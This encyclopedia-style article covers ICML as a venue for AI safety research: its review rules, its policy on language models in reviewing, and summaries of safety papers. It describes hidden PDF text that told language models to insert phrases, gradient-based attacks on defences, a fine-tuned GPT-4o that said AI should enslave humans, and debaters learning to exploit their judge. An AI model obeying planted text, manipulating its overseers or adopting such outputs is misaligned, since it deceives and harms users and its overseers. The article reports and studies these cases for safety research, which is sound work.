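# The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a venue for AI safety research

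## What ICML is and how work gets in

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly academic conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. It is the oldest of the field's three leading conferences; the others are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The International Machine Learning Society runs ICML. In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final publication rather than a preview of a journal article, so an ICML paper can help a researcher's standing as much as a paper in a good journal.

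AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their developers did not intend. Much of it circulates as preprints, blog posts and company reports that no outside referee has read. Referees review the safety papers submitted to ICML, and accepted papers reach an audience of machine learning researchers, most of whom work on other topics.

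### History and size

Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell organised the first meeting, the International Workshop on Machine Learning, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in July 1980. The present name dates from 1993. In 2015 ICML received 1,037 papers and accepted 270. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study run with the 2026 organisers, reports 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. ICML accepted 6,552 of the 2026 submissions, or 26.6%. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people on site when the conference opened in Seoul on 6 July, compared with 2,429 in Sydney in 2017. The 2026 conference was the first to sell out general registration.

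The acceptance rate has varied much less than the volume of papers, staying between about 21% and 28% since 2015. Some lists show a higher rate of 30.5% for 2024, based on 2,944 acceptances out of 9,653 submissions. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* gets 2,944 by adding 2,609 posters, 191 spotlights and 144 orals. Spotlights and orals are papers that the organisers single out, and orals are also given a talk. Both normally have a poster as well, so the total seems to count them twice. The same page has 2,610 papers with review records, which would put the rate at 27%.

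### An alignment problem at ICML 2000

Researchers were presenting work at ICML on questions that now belong to AI safety long before the field had a name. At the 2000 conference, at Stanford, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Ng and Russell studied the reverse problem, which is to watch an agent that already acts well and work out which reward function it is maximising, given knowledge of how its actions change its surroundings.

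They wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to build programs that learn a task from an expert. But the problem is closely related to alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People find it hard to write down what they want, so a system may have to infer it from what they do.

There is always more than one reward that could explain an agent's behaviour. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It always steps right, so it ends up staying in the right-hand cell. A reward of 1 per turn in that cell and 0 elsewhere explains this, but so does a reward of 50 there, or a penalty of 1 per turn in each of the other two cells. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because then every way of behaving earns the same total.

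Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a finite set of situations. Write R for the list of rewards, P for the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the action the agent takes, Q for the same table under some other action, I for the identity matrix, and γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The behaviour is optimal exactly when

(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

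holds in every entry, for every alternative action. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each situation, so the condition says that no alternative leads somewhere better. Setting R to zero always satisfies it.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for the rewards that maximise the gap in value between the action taken and the best alternative, summed over all situations. They capped the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would increase the sum. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple answers with many zeros.

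In the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and a cap of 1, the gaps add up to 0 for the all-zero reward and to 3.42 for a reward of 1 in the right-hand cell alone. Adding a reward of −1 in each of the other two cells raises the sum to 6.84, which is the highest score if there is no penalty. With a penalty of 2 per unit of reward, the single reward on the right scores highest. With a penalty above 3.42, the all-zero reward does. The answer therefore depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity, and the agent's behaviour does not determine that weight.

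### Three ways in

Safety work can get into ICML through the main track, the position paper track or a workshop. The main track takes original research, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings. The position paper track, which began in 2024, takes papers that argue for a view about what the field should do, and reviewers judge the argument whether or not they agree with it. In 2026 the main track received 23,918 submissions and the position track received 743. Workshops are one-day meetings on a single theme that researchers propose and run, each with its own lighter review. There were 44 in 2026.

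### The path of a main-track paper

In 2026 authors had to register an abstract by 23 January and upload the paper by 28 January. ICML allows eight pages of main text plus unlimited references and appendices. It lists safety as a topic under "trustworthy machine learning", beside fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability (research on how a model arrives at its outputs). Review is double-blind, so ICML does not tell authors and reviewers each other's names. Authors may still post the paper online if they do not advertise it as an ICML submission. Because safety is a small subfield, a reviewer will probably often know whose paper it is.

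Most submissions must name one author as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers as a condition of submitting. An author can fill this role for at most two submissions. Reciprocal reviewers need roughly the research experience of a second-year graduate student and main authorship of two peer-reviewed papers, and ICML aims to give each reviewer five or six papers. If a reviewer neglects the job, the organisers may desk-reject that reviewer's own papers, which means rejecting them for breaking a rule without judging their merit. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who ran the 2026 review as programme chairs, threatened the same penalty for "thinly sliced" work, where an author submits many small variations on one theme without citing and discussing them in each paper.

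Reviewers bid for papers they felt competent to judge and then had four weeks to review them. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, normally starts with four reviewers for each paper and must obtain at least three good-quality reviews. On ICML's review form, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall grade from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). In the subset that Kim and colleagues compared, the average paper scored about 3.3, slightly closer to "weak reject" than to "weak accept".

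Authors saw their reviews on 24 March. They could reply, the reviewer could respond, and the authors could answer once more, each time in at most 5,000 characters. Reviewers then had to explain in a final justification whether the reply had changed their view. The reviewers and area chair also discussed the paper out of the authors' sight before the area chair wrote a summary with a recommendation. Senior area chairs went over the borderline cases, the four programme chairs made the final decisions, and authors learned the outcome on 30 April.

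Two parts of ICML's acceptance standard help safety papers. ICML tells area chairs to accept sound, well-written and non-redundant work that is useful to "at least some fraction" of the community, so a paper on a narrow safety problem does not have to interest everyone. Reviewers are also supposed to count new insight from evaluating existing methods as originality, and a good deal of safety research consists of testing models that somebody else built.

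Most accepted papers get only a poster. In 2026 the organisers chose 168 for talks and about three times as many, roughly 2% of all submissions, as spotlights. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* how they chose the outstanding papers. They picked 53 candidates using reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations, with some from each of eight subject areas, and cut these to 22. A committee of 11 then reviewed the 22 with the names removed, and two members read each paper. The committee had no quota to fill, and chose two winners and five honourable mentions, one of which was about training language models against lie detectors.

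Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published the papers on 29 September in the *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026). In 2026 the organisers committed for the first time to publishing the reviews, the authors' replies and the originally submitted version of every accepted paper, so outsiders can check what referees objected to in a safety paper. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives a submission deadline of 22 January for the next conference, in Rio de Janeiro.

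### Ethics review and impact statements

In *ICML 2024*, that year's programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, announced ICML's first ethics review committee and made an ethics statement compulsory, which brought the conference closer to NeurIPS and ICLR. ICML still required the statement in 2026, as an "impact statement" on the work's broader consequences, placed at the end of the paper and outside the page limit. The requirement is very easy to satisfy, because authors who see nothing unusual to discuss may copy a stock text saying that the work aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many potential consequences needs highlighting.

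Reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns such as bias, privacy, legal compliance or inappropriate applications. The area chair may dismiss the flag, settle the matter with the authors, or pass the paper to the ethics reviewers, of whom there were 56 in 2026. Each paper sent to them should get two ethics reviews, which suggest fixes where possible. If the reviewers think the problem can't be fixed, an ethics chair gives a third opinion. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality.

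This probably does little about the risks that worry safety researchers. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* rules, authors must discuss risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, but need not discuss speculative ones that arise when people apply a general-purpose method in unforeseeable ways. Area chairs may also dismiss a flag on a purely theoretical paper if its results could serve many other uses equally well. These rules are practical for a conference with 24,000 submissions, but they also mean that a paper on making models more capable in general, which many safety researchers would regard as the risky kind, can go through with the stock text.

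ICML's disclosure rule may matter more, because AI companies publish a lot of research on the safety of their own models. The *Peer-review Ethics* guidelines require authors to declare financial interests, such as industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's own product. Reviewers and area chairs do not normally see the declaration, but an accepted paper must include a short version of it.

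### Language models in papers and reviews

In 2023 the organisers barred papers containing text generated by a language model, unless the text was part of the experiments. Authors could still use a model to edit their own writing. By 2026 they could use models for both writing and research if they took responsibility for the result.

Reviewing proved more divisive. In 2025 reviewers could not use language models at all. That November the incoming programme chairs polled past reviewers, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Only 74 people answered that poll, but the split was wide enough for the chairs to adopt two policies side by side in the main track:

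- **Policy A:** reviewers may not use a language model at any stage.
- **Policy B:** reviewers may use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, for questions to put to the authors, or for a draft of the review.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to follow it too. They required it for 29.4% of papers. All position-track reviewers worked under a ban.

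The chairs enforced Policy A harshly. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were reciprocal reviewers, and desk-rejected the 497 papers belonging to those 398, about 2% of all submissions. Co-authors lost their papers too, whether or not they knew about the violation. The violations were detected through hidden text in the PDFs that told any language model to insert two chosen phrases. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress that they were punishing reviewers for breaking a promise, not judging the quality of the reviews.

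This trap catches little more than careless reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer. It flagged around 1.5% of Policy A reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, which excluded the reviewers already caught, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted to using a model. The survey was voluntary, so the exact share is uncertain, but use was clearly far higher than the hidden text revealed.

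The choice of policy seems to have made almost no difference for authors. Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B to Policy A. The organisers accepted 27.0% of the papers that moved and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores differed by a hundredth of a point. Because so many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment is a better test of the rule than of how language models affect reviewers' judgement.

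## Safety papers in the main track: three cases and the overall count

ICML gave a best paper award to one safety paper in 2018 and another in 2024, and selected a third for a talk in 2025. These three did far better than most safety papers, so they aren't typical. But other researchers have since tested or built on them, so it is possible to see how well they have held up.

### Obfuscated gradients (2018)

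An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A typical attacker takes a photo that an image classifier labels correctly and changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The photo looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label.

Attackers who have a copy of the model can find these changes with its gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise the classifier's error. They move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, undo any change that goes over the limit, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

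By 2018 researchers were publishing many defences that stopped this attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of the defences it examined only made adversarial examples harder to find. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the photo. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change, still within the limit, can push the pixel to the next level, so photos that fool the classifier still exist.

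Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and an attack for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. The attacker runs the photo through the real defence but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Rounding barely alters the photo, so this is close enough to work.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence alters the photo at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
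- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, because the defence puts the photo through a long chain of calculations. The attacker searches only among photos that the chain would leave unchanged, so it drops out of the problem.

Athalye and colleagues then tried these attacks on nine defences from papers that ICLR had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed that their defences resisted an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those failed completely, with the classifier's accuracy under attack falling to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh failed partially, with accuracy falling to 55%. They kept each attack within the limits set in the defence's paper, so its authors could not object that the attack was unfair.

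The other two defences both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. That figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack than those tried could lower it.

The paper won the award for testing defences and proposed none of its own. Its most reusable part may be a list of warning signs that a test has gone wrong. For example, if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or if an attacker who may change the photo without limit still sometimes fails, the attack has got stuck and the defence's good score is little evidence that it works. Any safeguard may also look stronger than it is if its developers test it only against the usual attacks. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still covers the three types of obfuscated gradient.

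### Debate (2024)

As AI systems improve, people will find it harder to check their work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a model, picks one. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an able opponent was looking for the flaw.

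*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, each defending one of the answers in at most 150 words per turn. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not, so a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in it.

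For comparison, some judges had no help, and others questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The best debaters gave these results:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate therefore added 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. A model judge that could read the story was 92.5% accurate. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. When human judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations.

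The title refers to a second experiment. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to win over the judge. They rated each debater on the Elo scale familiar from chess, once for arguing correct answers (C) and once for arguing wrong ones (W). When two copies of a debater meet, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

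1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. If the correct side is rated 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they were right, so judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, more persuasion made judges less accurate. This difference may matter more than the headline figures, because developers commonly train models to win approval, and approval seems to be a safer target when there is an opponent.

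AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists the paper among that year's ten best. But the experiment favoured debate in several ways. The debaters were stronger than the judge only because they could see the story, and they could show the judge the missing evidence with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotation tool, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They also used models that developers had already trained to be fairly honest, so the result may not hold for a model that is trying to deceive.

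Later experiments removed the hidden text, and the gains became smaller and less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. In three of five model pairings, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions.

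In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, which suggests that a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit.

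Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They recruited about half the judges from people who started with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. Even after this improvement, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

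Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. So the case for debate with human judges is weaker but still stands, and the case for using a weaker model as the judge now looks doubtful. The effect of training on debates is also unsettled. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which it reduced cheating by the trained model and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

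### Emergent misalignment (2025)

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can become broadly malicious after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. ICML received 12,107 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and chose this paper for one of its 108 talks. In January 2026, *Nature* published an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

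The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in this training set contained a security hole and no warning about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to people who mentioned being bored. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

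Betley and colleagues used three control datasets to find the cause, and none produced similar behaviour. The first paired the same kind of request with secure code, to test whether any fine-tuning on code would have this effect. The second kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a security class. The third contained answers complying with harmful requests, to test whether the insecure code had simply removed the model's safety training.

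The second control is the most informative because it uses the same answers as the main experiment and changes only the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the intent behind the answers, and that code which secretly harms the user implies a malicious author. Models trained on the third control obeyed harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models usually refused them but volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions.

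The *Nature* version adds a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. It also describes training on number sequences that were full of numbers such as 666 and came from a model instructed to be evil. This had a similar effect, which was strongest when the test questions imitated the format of the training data. Other teams produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

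None of this explained why a model would become generally malicious when it only needed to learn to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026; published at ICLR) found that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets ended up with the same internal direction for misalignment, a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change the behaviour.

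A model can learn the narrow habit alone, but Soligo and colleagues had to add a training penalty to make it do so. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to perturbations. Soligo and colleagues also cite a survey in which experts failed to predict that the effects of narrow training would spread in this way.

Some later work is more sceptical. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the basic effect but finds it sensitive to trivial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the model misaligned repeatedly. The same experiments gave only limited support for a stable internal signature, which is hard to reconcile with Soligo and colleagues' result. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent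 misalignment*, an online post, argues that the usual scoring counts some answers that are not examples of the effect.

The effect seems real, since several teams have produced it in many models. The percentages are much less certain. They depend on the questions, the answer format and the model that does the scoring, so the 20% should not be read as a general rate.

### What referees liked and disliked

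*Nature* published the referees' reports on the extended version in a *Peer Review File*, which shows in unusual detail how reviewers argue about a safety paper. These referees were writing for a journal with a broad readership, so ICML's referees may have had different concerns.

The first referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility towards people very surprising, thought it showed that alignment is more fragile than researchers had believed, and recommended acceptance. The second called the observations "original, but of questionable significance" and still had substantial reservations after a revision. This referee objected that practitioners were unlikely to train a product on insecure code, that the paper neither explained the effect nor tested a defence, that "emergent" was hype, and that the authors treated models too much like people. The referee also thought the result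 unsurprising, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests.

The last objection is weak, since the third control dataset had already shown that loss of refusals is distinct from emergent misalignment. The objection about realism is stronger. The authors replied by citing an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, but by their own account that model became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. They left explanations and defences mostly to follow-up work. They also kept the name, arguing that researchers on language models already use "emergent" for behaviour that appears only in larger models.

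ICML's award committee had a similar reservation in 2026 about *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which received an honourable mention. The committee praised the paper for tackling an important problem and giving alignment researchers highly useful insights, but Agarwal and colleagues add that its framing of deception and honesty can seem "somewhat anthropomorphic". Both papers evidently succeeded despite this objection.

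### How much safety research gets in

The main track has accepted many other kinds of safety paper. A 2022 paper studied goal misgeneralization, where a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The 2023 papers included a study of reward model overoptimization, in which optimizing too hard for a learned measure of quality lowers the real quality, and a watermark that hides a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words. In 2024, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" examined whether a weak model's labels can bring out a stronger model's abilities. HarmBench, also from 2024, introduced a standard test of attacks that make models comply with harmful requests, and WMDP introduced a set of questions that measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

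DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified all 55,794 papers that the three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. It read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
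|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICML and ICLR only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of papers on safety was similar at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. If ICML's share in 2026 matched the three conferences' combined share of 8.3%, about 540 of its 6,552 accepted papers were on safety.

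The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Some topics that get a lot of attention among safety researchers hardly appear. There were nine papers on control (staying safe even if a model is working against its developers), three on biological risks and two on the welfare of AI systems. Each paper was counted under only one topic, so these figures will miss some work that overlaps with a bigger topic.

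Much of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link, or 16%. This is a lower bound, because the search used a fixed list of names and covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgements.

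The share of accepted papers that are about safety can rise because more safety papers are submitted, so the increase does not show that reviewers have become more favorable to them. If ICML accepted 540 safety papers in 2026, they would make up 8.3% of accepted papers whether 1,500 or 3,000 had been submitted. Their acceptance rate would be 36% in the first case and 18% in the second, compared with 26.6% for the conference overall.

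People outside ICML can't easily find out which is closer to the truth, because most rejected papers are not public. In 2025 ICML published the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agreed. Paper Copilot has ratings for 162 of the 8,847 submissions that ICML did not accept that year. Authors who agree to publish a rejection are probably not typical, so an estimate based on those 162 would be unreliable.

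Safety's share also depends heavily on how safety is defined, and ICML's much wider heading of "trustworthy machine learning" would give a larger share. The count's definition is narrower than it looks, even for adversarial examples. At ICLR 2018 alone, Athalye and colleagues identified twelve papers on resisting or detecting them, more than the nine safety papers counted across all three conferences in 2019. Most such work must have been classed as reliability, and their own paper, *Obfuscated Gradients*, might well have been too. With a broader definition, safety's share would have started higher and probably grown by much less than 25 times.

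## The position-paper track since 2024

Safety researchers disagree about many questions that experiments can't settle, such as which risks deserve the most attention and whether developers should let anyone download their models. A paper on one of these questions may have no new result to report, so it fits poorly in the main track. Kolter and colleagues created the position-paper track for 2024 because many of the most important discussions in machine learning were happening outside technical papers. Wagstaff (2023), the track's first chair, listed the AI safety community's concerns among the suggested topics in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*. NeurIPS opened a similar track in 2025.

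### How the track chooses papers

Reviewers ask whether a view deserves more exposure among machine learning researchers, even if they disagree with it. In 2026, for example, ICML accepted a paper in which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially, a claim many safety researchers would dispute.

Under ICML's 2026 rules, a position must be non-obvious and open to refutation. Authors must support it with reasoning and evidence and state it in the title after the word "Position:". Among ICML's invented examples, "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" would be an acceptable title, but "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" would not. The main text must include an "Alternative Views" section that describes at least one credible opposing position and responds to it, a requirement ICML added in 2025. In 2026, reviewers also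 began to judge whether authors explain who should do what next. Authors do not have to write an impact statement or supply a reciprocal reviewer.

The track is small. It accepted 75 papers in 2024 (ICML, 2024) and 73 in 2025 (ICML, 2025), but the fact sheets for those years do not give the number submitted. It received 743 submissions in 2026, but ICML's fact sheet for that year does not separate accepted position papers from the rest. The organisers of the first track expected its acceptance rate to be about the same as the main track's, according to a copy of their call in MyHuiban's *Conference Information* (2023). If the two rates have stayed similar, the track drew roughly 270 submissions in each of its first two years and accepted about 200 papers in 2026.

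Position papers have been much more likely than main-track papers to be selected for a talk. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 73 position papers in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), of which 12 (16%) are orals, compared with about 3% of main-track papers that year. Six of the 73 titles (8%) mention safety, alignment or existential risk. That is slightly above safety's 6.1% share of all papers at the three leading conferences in 2025, though counting titles is a crude method.

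### A safe harbour for outside testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that AI companies' terms of service deter people who could find faults in their products. The terms typically forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce abusive material. Companies wrote these rules to stop wrongdoers, but anyone testing the safeguards has to break the rules too, and the company may then close the tester's account or sue. ICML selected the paper for a talk, but not as one of that year's ten best papers.

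Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found its image generator plagiarising existing work. Only three of the seven appeared to have an appeals process. Meta and Anthropic offered legal protection for some security research, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

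This is good evidence that the threat exists, but it does not show how much research the threat prevents. The account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all gone ahead with testing. The authors acknowledge that this leaves out everyone who gave up.

They asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue testers who follow its disclosure rules, for example by reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping it confidential for 90 days. In the United States, the company would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that covers breaking digital locks. A company cannot waive criminal liability, so testers who deliberately generate illegal images would still risk prosecution.

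The technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts. A company could let universities and nonprofits vet researchers, give them access and answer for any misuse. A company that did not want to share that decision could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended unfairly.

One objection is that malicious users would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did rather than who they said they were, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at conduct after the event, but less well for account suspensions. A company that sees somebody extracting dangerous instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off, and waiting for a review could allow harm. Vetting by universities seems the better answer here, but it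 would leave out independent testers such as the artist.

Two companies had already taken some steps toward the paper's proposals when it came out. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft, but did not make the limits entirely clear. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. Longpre and colleagues also published an open letter, which hundreds of people signed. Several of the same authors published another position paper at ICML in 2025, "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", so they evidently did not think companies had solved the problem.

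### Marginal risk

A second 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dealt with open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Developers cannot withdraw an open model or monitor its use, and users can train away its safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older technology. For example, if a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, the added risk depends on whether a web search would have found the same information.

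Their method has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and the likely attacker, then the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and finally the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied this method to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete, though they noted that this did not necessarily make them wrong.

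In their two examples, they rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce and defences were weak. They rated it as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. The second rating describes the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to today's, which are far better at finding flaws. It also depended on their assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

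Comparing each model only with what is already available can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If every new release raises some risk by 5% over the last one, each looks harmless, but after 15 releases the risk has doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes this objection and recommends setting a limit on tolerable risk first. Marginal risk is still useful for judging what a particular release changes, but it cannot settle whether the total is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, and they left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

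### Should safety research cover jobs?

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that safety researchers work on too narrow a set of problems, mainly harmful content, manipulation and catastrophes such as bioterrorism. They think the greatest immediate risk may be that AI takes away people's livelihoods and their control over their working lives.

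Their most direct evidence is a study of online freelancing, in which advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to those for manual work after ChatGPT appeared. They also cite an experiment in which students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it. They argue that AI companies train on writers' and artists' work without fair payment and then sell products that compete with them.

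The freelancing result is cause for concern, but it is a poor guide to employment as a whole because freelance advertisements can disappear much faster than permanent jobs. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The April 2025 preprint bases its claim that AI mostly helps top scientists on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, and MIT announced the following month that it had no confidence in that study's data.

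Hazra and colleagues want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and to require companies to disclose their training data and watermark their models' output. They think watermarking has to be required by law because no company wants to be the first to do it, since its output might seem less natural than its rivals'. They also want royalties for the people whose work trains the models, and point to a scheme based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

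Under the formula, each contributor receives the average amount their work adds across every possible order of arrival. Suppose a model is worth nothing with neither of two authors' books, 6 with only the first author's, 2 with only the second's, and 10 with both. The first author adds 6 when arriving first and 8 when arriving second, and so receives 7. The second adds 2 when arriving first and 4 when arriving second, and so receives 3. With millions of authors, nobody could check every order, so any real scheme would have to approximate these averages.

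Many safety researchers would answer that they should concentrate on catastrophic risks because the stakes are highest. Hazra and colleagues reply that catastrophe can also build up gradually, as inequality and weaker education destabilise a society. They add that people are bad at assessing long-term catastrophic risks. The second reply weakens the first, because gradual collapse is itself a long-term catastrophic risk. They conclude that there is an "additional need" to focus on work, which is easier to defend than the priority in their title.

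They also mention the view that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but say little in reply except that generative AI can automate complex thinking in many industries at once.

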